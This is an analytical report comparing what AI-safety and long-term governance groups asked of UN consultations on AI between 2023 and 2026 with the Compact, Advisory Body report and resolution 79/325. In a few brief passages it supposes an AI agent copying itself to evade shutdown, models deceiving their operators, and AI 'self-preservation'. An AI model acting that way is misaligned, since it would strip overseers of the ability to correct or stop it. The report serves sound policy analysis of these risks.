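# What AI safety and long-term governance groups asked of UN consultations on AI, and what the UN adopted

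## The UN consultations on AI and the groups that wrote to them

Between 2023 and 2026 the United Nations (UN) used open calls to collect written comments from the public, known as submissions, on four pieces of work related to the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI): an agreement between states on digital cooperation, the reports of an expert advisory body, the design of a scientific panel, and a yearly meeting of governments. Submissions came from companies, universities, human rights organisations, private individuals, and a small number of groups whose main worry is that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale or slip out of human control. Each round ended in a public text, so these groups' requests can be compared with what the UN produced.

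| Round | Written input | Who ran it | Resulting text | Who settled the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | To 30 April 2023 | The Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, then ambassadors | Compact, September 2024 | Member states |
| Advisory Body | Papers to 30 September 2023; comments to 31 March 2024 | The Body, with a secretariat in the Envoy's office | Final Report, September 2024 | Experts |
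| Scientific Panel | 1–14 February 2025; comments on a draft in April | Ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Member states |
| Global Dialogue | To 30 April 2026 | Ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia | Co-Chairs' Summary, September 2026 | The two ambassadors |

### Four rounds of written input

The Global Digital Compact is the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York. *Understanding the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a briefing from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, traces the idea to Secretary-General António Guterres's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. The Envoy on Technology opened the consultation on the compact in May 2022. AI was one of many topics, which also included internet access and the protection of personal data.

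Under the UN's *Global Digital Compact how to engage guide*, anyone could contribute by filling in a survey form, and the UN displayed the results on a public page. It was much less clear what would happen to a submission after that. In a short email to one coalition, *Update on our input to the Global Digital Compact submitted last April* (2023), the UN Office of the Envoy on Technology confirmed receipt and promised "due consideration". The UN did not have to reply to the substance of a submission or explain why it did not act on a request.

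Almost seventeen months passed between the deadline and the adoption of the Compact. In 2024 states negotiated over a zero draft, the UN's term for the first full text put before them, which is then revised. The adopted Compact is an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to states but cannot bind them outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs, so the Compact is a political commitment that no court can enforce. For a request in a submission to reach the final text, a drafter had to pick it up and every delegation had to tolerate it, because states try to settle such texts by consensus. Groups outside government have no vote in these negotiations, but they can supply wording and arguments in the hope that a delegation will adopt them as its own.

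The second round ran alongside the first. The UN issued its *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance* before the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had met. The call invited texts of about 2,000 words on the main issues, current efforts and possible models for institutions. Guterres convened the Body on 26 October 2023. It published its Interim Report in December 2023 and its Final Report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. Respondents commented on the Interim Report through an online form. According to the notice on eTrade for all's *Interim Report* page, the form was only in English for lack of time and money, the Body's secretariat might contact respondents with questions, and inputs "may be considered".

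No state negotiated either report. The UN AI Advisory Body's members served in a personal capacity, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, describes the text as a "majority consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. A written argument therefore had to persuade only a group of experts, without the foreign ministry approval needed in the Compact talks. But persuading them achieved less, because the final report is advice without legal force, and most of its recommendations could take effect only if states wrote them into a text of their own.

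In the Compact, states decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, but left the design for later. The President of the General Assembly gave that task to the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. Their timetable, on eTrade for all's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, gave "stakeholders" (the UN's word for participants who are not governments) two weeks to write and three hours to speak. On 28 February 2025 the ambassadors circulated an elements paper, an outline of the points on which they saw broad agreement. A covering letter from the UN (2025) describes the outline as prepared from member states' inputs and written contributions and "considering" the meeting with stakeholders. The wording may only be diplomatic habit, but it ranks governments' contributions above those of stakeholders.

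Stakeholders had a second chance to comment after the zero draft of 19 March 2025. The ambassadors heard them on 2 April, and two days later a coalition of organisations and individuals sent joint comments in *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a document from the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), both for non-military AI only. It does not oblige states to regulate anything, but it takes effect within the UN because the Assembly can found UN bodies and instruct the Secretary-General. Its clause on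 who may sit on the Scientific Panel, for example, governs the Panel's membership. A request included in this resolution therefore probably has more practical effect than one included in a statement of principle in the Compact.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as Co-Chairs. The form for written input let respondents choose up to four of the themes in resolution 79/325 and gave them 300 words to explain the choice, according to the question that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) reproduces in its submission. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, reported more than 1,500 submissions in its press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments, the only respondents with votes in UN negotiations, were also the only category to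 rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use and govern AI) first. Most of the other categories put safety first.

The Co-Chairs' Summary is the two ambassadors' account of the Dialogue, issued on 8 September 2026. It runs to 18 pages, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). States did not negotiate it, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* guide for civil society points out. The Co-Chairs could therefore include a submitter's point without anyone's permission, but its inclusion commits no government. The Summary may still matter later because resolution 79/325 requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, set for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, to take the earlier summaries into account and to consult governments in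 order to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings then feed into a review of the Compact.

### The groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in the United States in 2014, is the best known of the groups that wrote to the UN about large-scale AI risk. It campaigns and funds research on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI discloses that its largest gift was a 2021 cryptocurrency donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

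The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva, near the UN's European headquarters. It works with diplomats and UN staff and focuses on the multilateral system, while most of the other groups work on the UN only as a sideline. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London, advises mainly the British government on extreme risks, especially AI and biological threats. The Centre for Future Generations, in Brussels, does similar policy work on emerging technologies, mostly for a European institutional audience.

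Two of the groups belong to the University of Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was, at the time of the Compact and Advisory Body consultations, a research centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, including how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies the policy and institutions around AI. Its white paper on the Scientific Panel (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) lists authors who also hold posts at the University of California, Santa Barbara, at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate research organisation. They revised the paper to take account of the zero draft of 19 March.

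Unlike all of these groups, Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests AI systems itself. It looks mainly for deception, such as whether a model will pursue a goal while hiding this from the people who run it.

### Loss of control, catastrophic risk and existential risk

These groups use three terms for the dangers they describe. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's computer network might copy itself to servers elsewhere, and the copies might keep running after engineers switch off the original. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. A terrorist group could, for instance, use an AI system to help design a virus that kills tens of millions of people before societies recover. Existential risk is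 the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad and irreversible outcome. For example, AI systems that nobody can stop might take over the land, energy and materials people need to live, until no people are left.

Loss of control is a kind of failure, while the other two terms describe the scale of the damage, so one can occur without the other. The runaway agent might only run up a bill. The virus involves no loss of control, since the AI system did what its users wanted. Many people would find the step from tens of millions of deaths to extinction too remote to plan for. Some philosophers, including several who worked at GPI, consider that step the most important because extinction also rules out every later generation.

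Resolution 79/325 contains none of the three terms. Its closest phrases are "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight", which are broad. Human oversight could mean a caseworker checking an automated decision on someone's benefits or an engineer with the power to shut down a dangerous system, but only the engineer's role has much to do with loss of control. Not every clause on oversight or safety should therefore be read as an answer to a request about catastrophe.

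### Comparing requests with texts

Each comparison of a request with a UN text receives one of three grades. "Adopted" means that the text contains the substance of the request, even if the wording differs. "Adopted in weaker form" means that the text takes up the same subject but with a narrower scope, a softer verb, a longer interval, or an aim that lacks the requested mechanism. "Absent" means that nothing in the text answers the request. The same proposal can therefore be adopted in the Final Report and absent from resolution 79/325.

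The Advisory Body's own recommendations illustrate the scale. The Body recommended that a scientific panel issue an annual report, and resolution 79/325 provides for one, so that recommendation is rated "adopted". It recommended a policy dialogue twice a year, and the resolution provides for one a year, so that is rated "adopted in weaker form". It also wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The resolution has no such provision, so that is rated "absent". Even the Secretary-General's chosen experts got only part of what they recommended, which gives context for outside groups' low scores.

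A good score needs just as much care, because a request can match a text without having caused it. For example, the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposed an advisory body on AI, as the UN AI Advisory Body notes in the first lines of its Final Report. Groups concerned with AI risk endorsed the idea in their submissions on the Compact in the spring of 2023, and Guterres formed the body that October. Their support may have helped or made no difference, and the order of events is not enough to tell which.

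It is also hard to tell whether one UN text influenced another. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, notes that the Advisory Body recommended both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue before the Compact included them. But the Body's Final Report came out in the same month as the Compact, when states had been negotiating for most of the year, so any influence its advice had on the Compact must have come earlier, through the Interim Report or in conversation. Both may also have drawn on an idea already in circulation, since the comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-backed body that assesses climate science, was familiar by then.

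The number of submissions also makes influence hard to trace. There were more than 1,500 in 2026, and safety topped the list for most categories of respondent, so a sentence about safety in the Co-Chairs' Summary would match many requests, and no single group could claim it. A group could also have had more influence than its submission suggests, because written submissions are only one channel, and perhaps not the strongest. Global Partners Digital advises civil society groups to approach national delegations directly, and such conversations rarely leave a public record. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, was a member of the Advisory Body, serving in a personal capacity like the other members.

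There would be better evidence that a submission influenced the text if an unusual phrase appeared first in the submission and then in the next draft, if a clause that only one group had requested was added between the zero draft and the final text, or if a drafter said where a provision came from. Without such evidence, "adopted" means only that the two documents are similar. A group whose request is marked "absent" may still have helped to keep out a worse clause, which the final text would not show.

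## The Future of Life Institute's joint submission on the Global Digital Compact, 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent the UN two papers on the Compact in 2023. In March it filed its own *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). In April it filed a joint submission, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), which combines the views of 41 people from 25 organisations, including FLI. Several passages appear in both papers almost word for word, so some of the joint requests can be traced to the March paper.

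Both papers answer the two prompts the UN put to everyone. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, restates these as requests for core principles that governments, companies, civil society and others should adhere to, and for key commitments, pledges or actions that each of them should take. The UN also encouraged groups to hold their own discussions and send in the results, and the joint submission came out of that invitation. It had less competition than later submissions would have. Komaitis (2024), in a review of the Compact process published by Australia's domain-name administrator, counts 178 written inputs by April 2023, including one duplicate.

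### The institute's earlier work with the UN

FLI had worked with the UN on AI before. In 2018 Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. After the panel reported in June 2019, the UN set up round tables of experts to discuss its recommendations and chose "champions" to lead each one. The UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) lists six champions for the AI round table: the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN's data unit Global Pulse, the office of a UN special adviser, and FLI. FLI was the only champion that was neither a government nor part of the UN. OpenAI, DeepMind and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were ordinary members of the same round table.

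FLI says on its web page *Global AI governance at the UN* that it and the other champions recommended the advisory body on AI that the Roadmap proposed. This is FLI's own account, but it fits the United Nations' description of the process, in which the round tables supplied input for the Roadmap.

If FLI contributed to the creation of the Advisory Body, it more likely did so through its work in 2020 than through either of its papers on the Compact, which repeated a request it had already helped to make.

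### How 41 people produced one text

FLI ran the joint consultation in three rounds in March 2023, starting with a six-question survey open from 1 to 10 March. Two of the questions were the UN's prompts. FLI also asked what the UN should do about AI, what it should stay away from, whether respondents had known of the Compact process, and whether they planned to send in their own views. The participants returned 224 ideas, of which 93 were principles and 63 were commitments, pledges or actions. The remaining 68 are evidently the 34 answers to each of the two questions about the UN's role.

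For the second round, FLI staff grouped similar principles and actions and put them on an online platform, where participants could comment and vote them up or down. Participants cast 458 votes, 253 on principles and 205 on actions, and left 56 comments. The third round was a one-hour video call in which FLI presented the results and heard reactions. FLI staff condensed the most popular ideas into five principles and a list of actions, grouped by who would have to carry them out. Two annexes reproduce the prioritised ideas at greater length, some still in the first person.

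The method let people from very different organisations speak frankly, since they could give all their input anonymously. It also makes the result hard to interpret. FLI did not publish the votes for each idea, so outsiders cannot tell a proposal that almost everyone supported from one that barely passed. There were only about three votes per proposed principle or action, counting those for and against. The document lists participants but no signatories, so it is weaker evidence of what, say, DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI wanted than their own submissions would be.

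On a generous count, eight of the 25 organisations that took part worry chiefly about catastrophe: FLI, the Simon Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Legal Priorities Project, AI Governance and Safety Canada, Concordia and The Future Society. They supplied only nine of the 41 participants, while Chile's national AI centre alone supplied seven. The other organisations included the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries), a Latin American development bank, and research institutes such as Brookings and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work on AI covers a much wider range of harms.

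Although the proposals were anonymous, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) almost certainly entered five of the prioritised actions itself, since they repeat passages of its own March submission with little change. They call for more funding for AI safety research, a multi-stakeholder advisory body, a panel of AI experts, work by AI companies on the UN's development goals, and a way to share extreme AI profits with the rest of the world. This was not improper, as FLI was one of the 25 participants. But FLI also organised the process, sorted all the proposals and drafted the final text, so the joint submission is not fully independent support for FLI's existing requests.

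### The requests that bear on catastrophic risk

The five principles are risk mitigation throughout an AI system's life, transparency and explainability, accountability, fairness, and shared prosperity. Much of the discussion of them concerns harms such as a discriminatory decision that the person affected cannot understand or appeal. The principle on risk is the most relevant to catastrophe. The participants wanted developers to look for harm to society as a whole as well as to individuals, both during design and development and after release. In an annex, one participant also warned that AI systems that each work properly alone could produce bad outcomes when they interact.

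The actions are more specific. FLI staff divided them among all stakeholders, the UN, regulators, independent third parties, and the designers, developers and deployers of AI systems. Seven of the actions relate to catastrophic risk, and their wording often differs between the main text and the annex.

| Request | Main text | Annex of prioritised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert body modelled on the climate panel | The UN should create one | The same, with the power to make recommendations |
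| Monitoring of state-of-the-art models | Only general monitoring of AI's impact | Measure their capabilities; require developers to disclose audit results |
| Accident database | Part of the UN's country assessments | The same |
| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | For people who disclose large-scale risks |
| Safety rules for research and development | Developers should adopt good practices | "Guardrails" for research and development |
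| Independent inspection | Before deployment, as self-governance | Access for outside researchers, with legal protection |
| Bar on non-human control of nuclear launches | "Consideration of" a ban | The Compact could recommend a general ban |

The proposed expert body is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the main text, it would analyse the most important AI challenges and build consensus on them. In the annex, it is a "High-Level Panel of AI Experts" that would also make recommendations. That goes beyond the role of the IPCC, which sets out what the evidence implies for different policies but does not tell governments which to choose. FLI argues for the body in its own paper on the grounds that AI developers share what they learn about risk selectively, or keep it secret to protect a commercial advantage. An expert panel could only partly solve this problem.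 It could collect and weigh public information, but it would need a way to get companies to hand over the rest.

A participant's proposal in the annex gives three options for identifying dangerous models: measuring what the most capable systems can do, requiring developers to report audit results to policymakers, and protecting whistleblowers, such as software engineers at leading AI laboratories, who disclose information about systems that pose "large-scale societal risks". Of the proposals in the document, this is probably the one most directly aimed at the dangers FLI is known for warning about. FLI staff left it out of the main text, which proposes that the UN monitor the "possible and real impact" of AI in general.

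The main text did include the accident database, but as part of the Common Country Assessments, the studies of a country's situation that UN teams write to plan their development work. The UN does not run such programmes in the United States or the United Kingdom, where companies were building many of the most capable models in 2023. The database might therefore include a failed welfare algorithm in a country that receives UN support but omit a serious accident at a laboratory in San Francisco or London.

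Another annex entry concerns accidents inside laboratories. A participant quoted academic research which found that several leading companies had agreed on good practices for releasing language models safely, but that no publicly known agreement covered the research and development before release. There was also no place to report safety incidents from that stage. The participant wanted "guardrails" on research and development, but did not say what they should forbid. This matters for loss of control because a system could evade its operators before anyone decides to sell it. In the main text, the request became advice to developers to follow the latest safety research, spend their own money on finding good practices, and adopt them quickly.

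The request for independent inspection also changed between the annex and the main text. The annex entry would give outside researchers access to cutting-edge models and a "safe harbour", meaning that a company could not have them prosecuted for probing its system. The main text usefully adds that inspection takes place before deployment, when a regulator or the developer can still stop the release. But its sentence about prosecution seems to protect developers who open their systems to inspection, and no longer mentions the researchers. FLI also placed the request among "self-governance initiatives", so a developer would be free to refuse. Under a separate, firmer passage for regulators, governments could give independent parties a mandate to test any system above a set risk threshold and audit where its training data came from.

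A participant suggested that the Compact recommend a general ban on non-human control over nuclear launches, and noted that the United Kingdom and the United States had already made similar commitments. The main text includes only "consideration" of a ban, at the end of a list of military topics that also includes incident reporting, de-escalation and the auditing of military AI systems.

In most of these cases, the stronger version is in the annex. The main text ends on page 13 of 26, and an official with 177 other inputs to read could easily have stopped there.

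### An atomic energy agency "in theory"

In a footnote to the sentence about the climate panel, Future of Life Institute staff mention the most powerful institution in the joint submission, an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. They attribute the proposals for it to "the literature" and write that "[i]n theory, such a body could have enforcement authority" over systems that pose high risks to society.

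The IPCC reviews evidence, while the IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, and can report violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with powers like the IAEA's might inspect the data centres where companies train large models, but no treaty gives anyone that right, and software is far easier to copy and hide than enriched uranium.

The footnote has no citation, but such proposals existed. In a transcript from Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), a speaker called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency and adapted the IAEA's description of itself to define the new agency's work. The footnote mentions the idea without endorsing it. The submission does not request such an agency in its main text or annex, and the annex mentions the IAEA only among existing disarmament arrangements that need "future-proofing".

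FLI went slightly further in its own March submission, which included the agency in the body of the text as a possible later stage. FLI wrote that if the expert panel improved coordination between countries, "future efforts" could design an agency that emulates the IAEA's mission and lets the UN take action on AI safety. This is one conditional sentence at the end of a paragraph, and it does not mention enforcement. FLI did not ask the UN to start work on an agency in either paper.

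The participants' views on the UN may help to explain the restraint. They overwhelmingly saw its main role as a convenor, the only forum where every country has a seat. Asked what it should avoid, they were less enthusiastic about initiatives that nobody has much incentive to enforce or implement, such as another set of principles, which companies could use to look ethical without changing anything. They also doubted that states with conflicting interests could agree on guidance for regulation that puts democracy and human rights first. That doubt is a reason not to expect the UN to create an agency with real powers, even though the complaint about weak incentives could be read as an argument for one.

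### What the institute asked for alone

FLI's own submission has four principles: risk identification and mitigation, technological partnership, shared benefit, and "loyalty", meaning that an AI system should put its user's interests first. A virtual assistant that recommends a product because the seller paid its developer would violate the loyalty principle. This principle is not on the joint list.

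Some of FLI's own requests were firmer or more specific than the joint ones. It wanted AI laboratories to secure their infrastructure against leaks of data or systems, similar to the graded biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It included whistleblower programmes in the main text. It also backed a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and reported that more than 80 countries supported the idea. The joint submission proposed only best practices and agreed procedures for such weapons, apart from the possible nuclear ban.

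The "advisory body" in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paper was a forum where every country could discuss any question of AI governance, unlike the body of experts that Guterres formed that October. FLI's example of a more limited forum was the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under a convention on conventional weapons that 67 member states had not joined. FLI argued that the scope of those talks also restricted discussion of arms races, automated escalation and autonomy in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A forum open to all states and all AI topics would cover several possible causes of catastrophe, though FLI did not use the word "catastrophe".

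### The missing vocabulary

Neither the joint submission nor FLI's own March submission uses the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic", or the phrase "loss of control". The closest wording in the joint submission is "large-scale societal risks" in the annex and a footnote's reference to systems that pose high risks for society.

FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in the same month that it held the consultation, but the joint submission contains no request to pause, slow or limit the training of any system.

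FLI also described itself differently to different readers. In its *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023), addressed to the British prime minister in September, FLI said it works on "reducing global catastrophic and existential risks from powerful technologies". In its March letter to the UN's Envoy on Technology, it had described its work as fostering the benefits of technology and mitigating its risks. FLI may have judged that diplomats would respond better to milder language.

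The survey form offers a more mundane explanation for the lack of alarming words in the joint text. FLI asked for principles directly related to AI governance and to the UN's 2030 agenda on sustainable development, and told participants to consider the "viability" of their suggestions. Anyone who proposed government action had to state it concretely and support it with examples. A participant whose main fear was human extinction would have had trouble meeting these requirements, and could have found few examples of governments acting on that fear. The group was mixed, so its votes then probably favoured ideas that many could accept. The wording is therefore poor evidence that the participants were not alarmed.

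### Who knew about the Compact

FLI also asked the participants about the consultation itself. Of the 34 who responded, 18 (52.9%) had not been aware of the Compact process, and the same number did not plan to send the UN their own response.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports the awareness figure as a share of "institutions", but the 34 responses came from 25 organisations, so some respondents must have worked at the same one. The sample is also small and limited to people who accepted FLI's invitation. Still, the respondents worked on AI governance, some of them at well-known research institutes, and the deadline was less than two months away. Awareness was presumably lower among organisations with no special interest in the subject.

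In the final call, several participants explained why organisations had not taken part. Many had no staff with time to find and answer UN consultations. They also doubted that the effort would be worthwhile, because they did not know how the process would shape international AI governance, how a submission might affect the Summit of the Future, or who was really in charge. The UN had so many AI initiatives that they were unsure which to choose. These doubts were reasonable, since the UN did not have to respond to the substance of any submission.

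To address this, FLI proposed that the UN appoint organisations as "ambassadors" for a theme or region. They would publicise the consultation and form coalitions, and in return gain standing among their peers. This might well have raised awareness, but it would have done little for a group that already knew about the consultation and doubted that anyone would act on its response.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

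Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), took part in the consultation on behalf of the think tank. The input was anonymous, so none of the ideas can be attributed to her, and her name on the list does not commit CLTR to any particular request.

A web search found no submission by CLTR alone to any UN consultation on AI. The search did not cover the individual inputs to the Advisory Body, the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, so CLTR may have written to one of them. If it did not, the reasons participants gave in the final call would fit a think tank that mainly advises the British government. The Simon Institute, which also took part, did write separately, and its *GDC submission* was designed to complement what others had already sent.

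## The Simon Institute's submissions on the Global Digital Compact, 2023 and 2024

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance took part in FLI's joint consultation and also made two submissions of its own to the UN, one in 2023 and one in April 2024, when states had a first draft of the Compact to react to. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, its 2023 submission, focuses on foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, whereas the joint submission covered AI in general.

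### Why the institute chose foundation models

In the six months before writing its submission, the institute held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, national delegates, company staff, civil society groups and international civil servants. AI governance emerged as a priority for the Compact. Staff then read what other organisations had filed by 31 January 2023, three months before the deadline, and aimed to write a "maximally complementary" submission. They considered AI regulation a vast topic on which the UN already had many strong contributions, so they focused on foundation models, with ChatGPT as their example.

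Timing probably explains much of the gap they saw. The consultation opened in May 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November, so some early respondents must have written before using such a system. Because of the cut-off date, the institute also could not consider anything that arrived in the last three months, including FLI's March paper, which covers several of the same subjects.

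It is unclear whether an unusual submission does better than one that repeats what others say, since a UN official might notice a point that nobody else makes or give more weight to one that fifty organisations make. The institute did at least try its ideas on people outside AI safety. It discussed human rights with campaigners in Geneva and incident reporting with a Swiss think tank, and it interviewed members of technical standards bodies.

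### The alignment problem, for diplomats

In one short paragraph on the technology, the institute said that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them. It said that the systems gain abilities as developers add computing power, but that nobody can predict which ones, and that even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions. It then described the alignment problem as the inability to "robustly align these systems with human values".

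This is a good start for a diplomat with no technical training, because it shows why ordinary product regulation fits foundation models badly. A lift manufacturer can specify what a lift does and test it against that specification, but the developer of a foundation model discovers much of what the model can do after building it.

The paragraph is less reliable on how models are grown. The institute attributed this growth to human feedback, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT gets most of its abilities earlier, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Human feedback then shapes how it answers. This matters for safety policy because a dangerous ability may exist before anyone gives feedback, and the feedback may only teach the model not to display it.

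The phrase "human values" also invites 193 governments to ask whose values are meant. The institute could have avoided some of that argument with a narrower example, such as a system that keeps running when its operators try to switch it off. Even governments that agree on little else would agree that this is a problem.

Like FLI, the institute did not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic", although *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on the digital policy website Digital Watch, reports that the institute was founded in 2021 to help the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks. The institute was still more direct than the joint submission, which referred to "large-scale societal risks". It wrote that, according to experts, AI could "undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate the human psyche" if developers kept scaling up their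 models. In an overview table, it also listed "self-preservation" beside bias as an example of an AI risk. It did not explain the term, which presumably means that a system resists being shut down or changed, though few diplomats would have known this in early 2023.

### Do bias, surveillance and loss of control share causes?

The institute mainly argued that the present and future risks of foundation models share two causes: weak accountability for the companies that develop the models, and a shortage of interpretability tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings to find out why it produces a given output. It listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as present dangers, and added the future threats to human control. People who worry about different harms could therefore campaign for the same solutions.

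This was useful to tell diplomats. Campaigners against present harms such as discrimination often suspected that talk of runaway AI would draw attention and money away from them. If the institute was right, a delegate who thought loss of control was science fiction could still support its proposals because they would also help people refused loans by biased systems.

The claim about causes fits loss of control best, because operators who cannot see why a model acts as it does have trouble telling whether it will follow their instructions in a new situation. The claim fits bias fairly well, though investigators can often find bias without looking inside the model, by comparing the share of applicants it rejects from each group. Much of the bias also comes from data that records past discrimination.

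Surveillance is the difficult case. When a government uses AI to track dissidents, the system works as its owner intends. Better interpretability would not protect the dissidents and might make the system more reliable. Accountability could help them only if it applied to the government, but the institute was writing about the companies that build the models. Inequality poses a similar problem because it depends partly on who owns the models and who can afford them. In its table, the institute made the milder, more defensible claim that diverse risks have "similar origins and solutions".

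Even where interpretability is relevant, the institute expected a lot of it. It wrote that developers could not reliably align these models "unless" more investment in interpretability made them easier to understand. But engineers who discover that a model has learned to deceive them may still not know how to train the deception out.

Accountability also works differently at different scales. The institute pointed out that a few large corporations build the most advanced systems, a single country has trouble regulating them, and opaque models make liability hard to establish. A rejected loan applicant can sue the lender afterwards, and the lender can pay the damages. The damages from a catastrophe might exceed everything the company responsible owns, so accountability would have to come mostly from checks made in advance.

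Still, harms with different causes can have a remedy in common, so the institute's four actions need separate tests.

### Scholarships and forecasters

The first action is a capacity-building programme for AI expertise "within the UN". The institute proposed scholarships that would bring specialists from poorer countries to cities with a strong AI industry, and gave Beijing, San Francisco and London as examples. It also wanted the then-proposed UN Futures Lab to hire people who forecast AI's opportunities and harms, along the lines of Epoch, which researches trends in AI.

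The forecasting idea may have come from the institute's own events. According to Digital Watch, participants at the institute's January 2023 workshop discussed how to bring forecasting techniques into the UN's work on the Sustainable Development Goals.

The scholarships fit the programme's title less well than the Futures Lab does. The lab's forecasters would be UN staff, but a scholar from Ghana might return to a ministry in Accra or take a job in San Francisco, and either way the UN itself would not gain an expert. The institute did not say how many scholarships it wanted, who would pay for them, or whether scholars would have to go home. The forecasters would also face a problem that the institute had described to diplomats, that nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will gain. They could more easily estimate how much computing power developers will have in two years, which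 would give governments some warning, but governments would not know from this what to prepare for.

The institute suggested supplementing a "UN AI Experts Board" with assemblies of ordinary citizens from around the world, to balance the experts. The overview table calls this board an "Ethics Board". The institute may have meant the advisory body that the UN had been planning since 2020.

Expertise is clearly a shared remedy, because officials who understand how a model works are better placed to regulate both biased models and dangerous ones. They may still not act, especially if their own government uses AI for surveillance.

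### A forum for auditors

The second action is international consensus on independent audits of advanced AI systems. The institute observed that the auditing field was growing fast but remained concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom. It wanted the Compact to call for auditors to coordinate through a multilateral forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Regulatory Cooperation Forum.

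The IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Forum* page describes the forum as a "member-driven" group of nuclear safety regulators who share knowledge and experience. Some members come from countries with advanced nuclear power programmes, and others from countries that plan to introduce or expand nuclear power. The agency's inspectors are not involved. The forum began at a conference in Cape Town in December 2009, according to Mining Weekly's *International nuclear regulatory body selects South African for key post*. By 2020 it included regulators from 26 countries, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency.

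The forum's main work is to match newcomers with experienced regulators. The IAEA, its secretariat, says members coordinate their support for "active recipients", countries that have their government's backing and show a commitment to building a regulatory system on the agency's safety standards. Members also meet in plenary and bilaterally. The forum's plan for 2020–2024 covered six difficulties these countries commonly face, including keeping a regulator independent, funding it and finding enough staff. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus, which the IAEA cites as examples of newcomers, both began commercial operation of their first nuclear plants in 2021.

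The forum's members exchange information and help each other, but the forum has no equivalent of the inspectors' access to nuclear sites or the agency's route to the UN Security Council. Safety remains "the responsibility of individual countries", according to the IAEA's report on the forum's 2020 meeting, so a country that ignores good advice faces no penalty from the forum.

The model would be weaker still for AI. Nuclear regulators have the legal power in their own countries to refuse a licence or order a reactor to close. In 2023 most AI auditors were private firms or researchers, who saw only what a developer chose to show them. A forum would let them exchange methods but would not give them more access. Nuclear regulators can also refer to the IAEA's safety standards, while AI auditors had no agreed equivalent.

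The institute did not regard access as a serious obstacle. It called audits a "win-win" because companies are eager to prove that they can be trusted before they deploy an advanced system. Some are, but they can still choose a friendly auditor or withhold their most worrying model, and companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. The institute's optimism also fits poorly with its warning that frontier AI corporations are hard to regulate.

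There are still good reasons to want such a forum. States could set one up without a treaty, and it could help with the problem of geographic concentration, because British and American auditors could train colleagues in Nairobi or Santiago. Advice need not come only from rich countries. Lydie Evrard, a deputy head of the IAEA, has praised the nuclear forum for letting advanced recipients of help advise other recipients.

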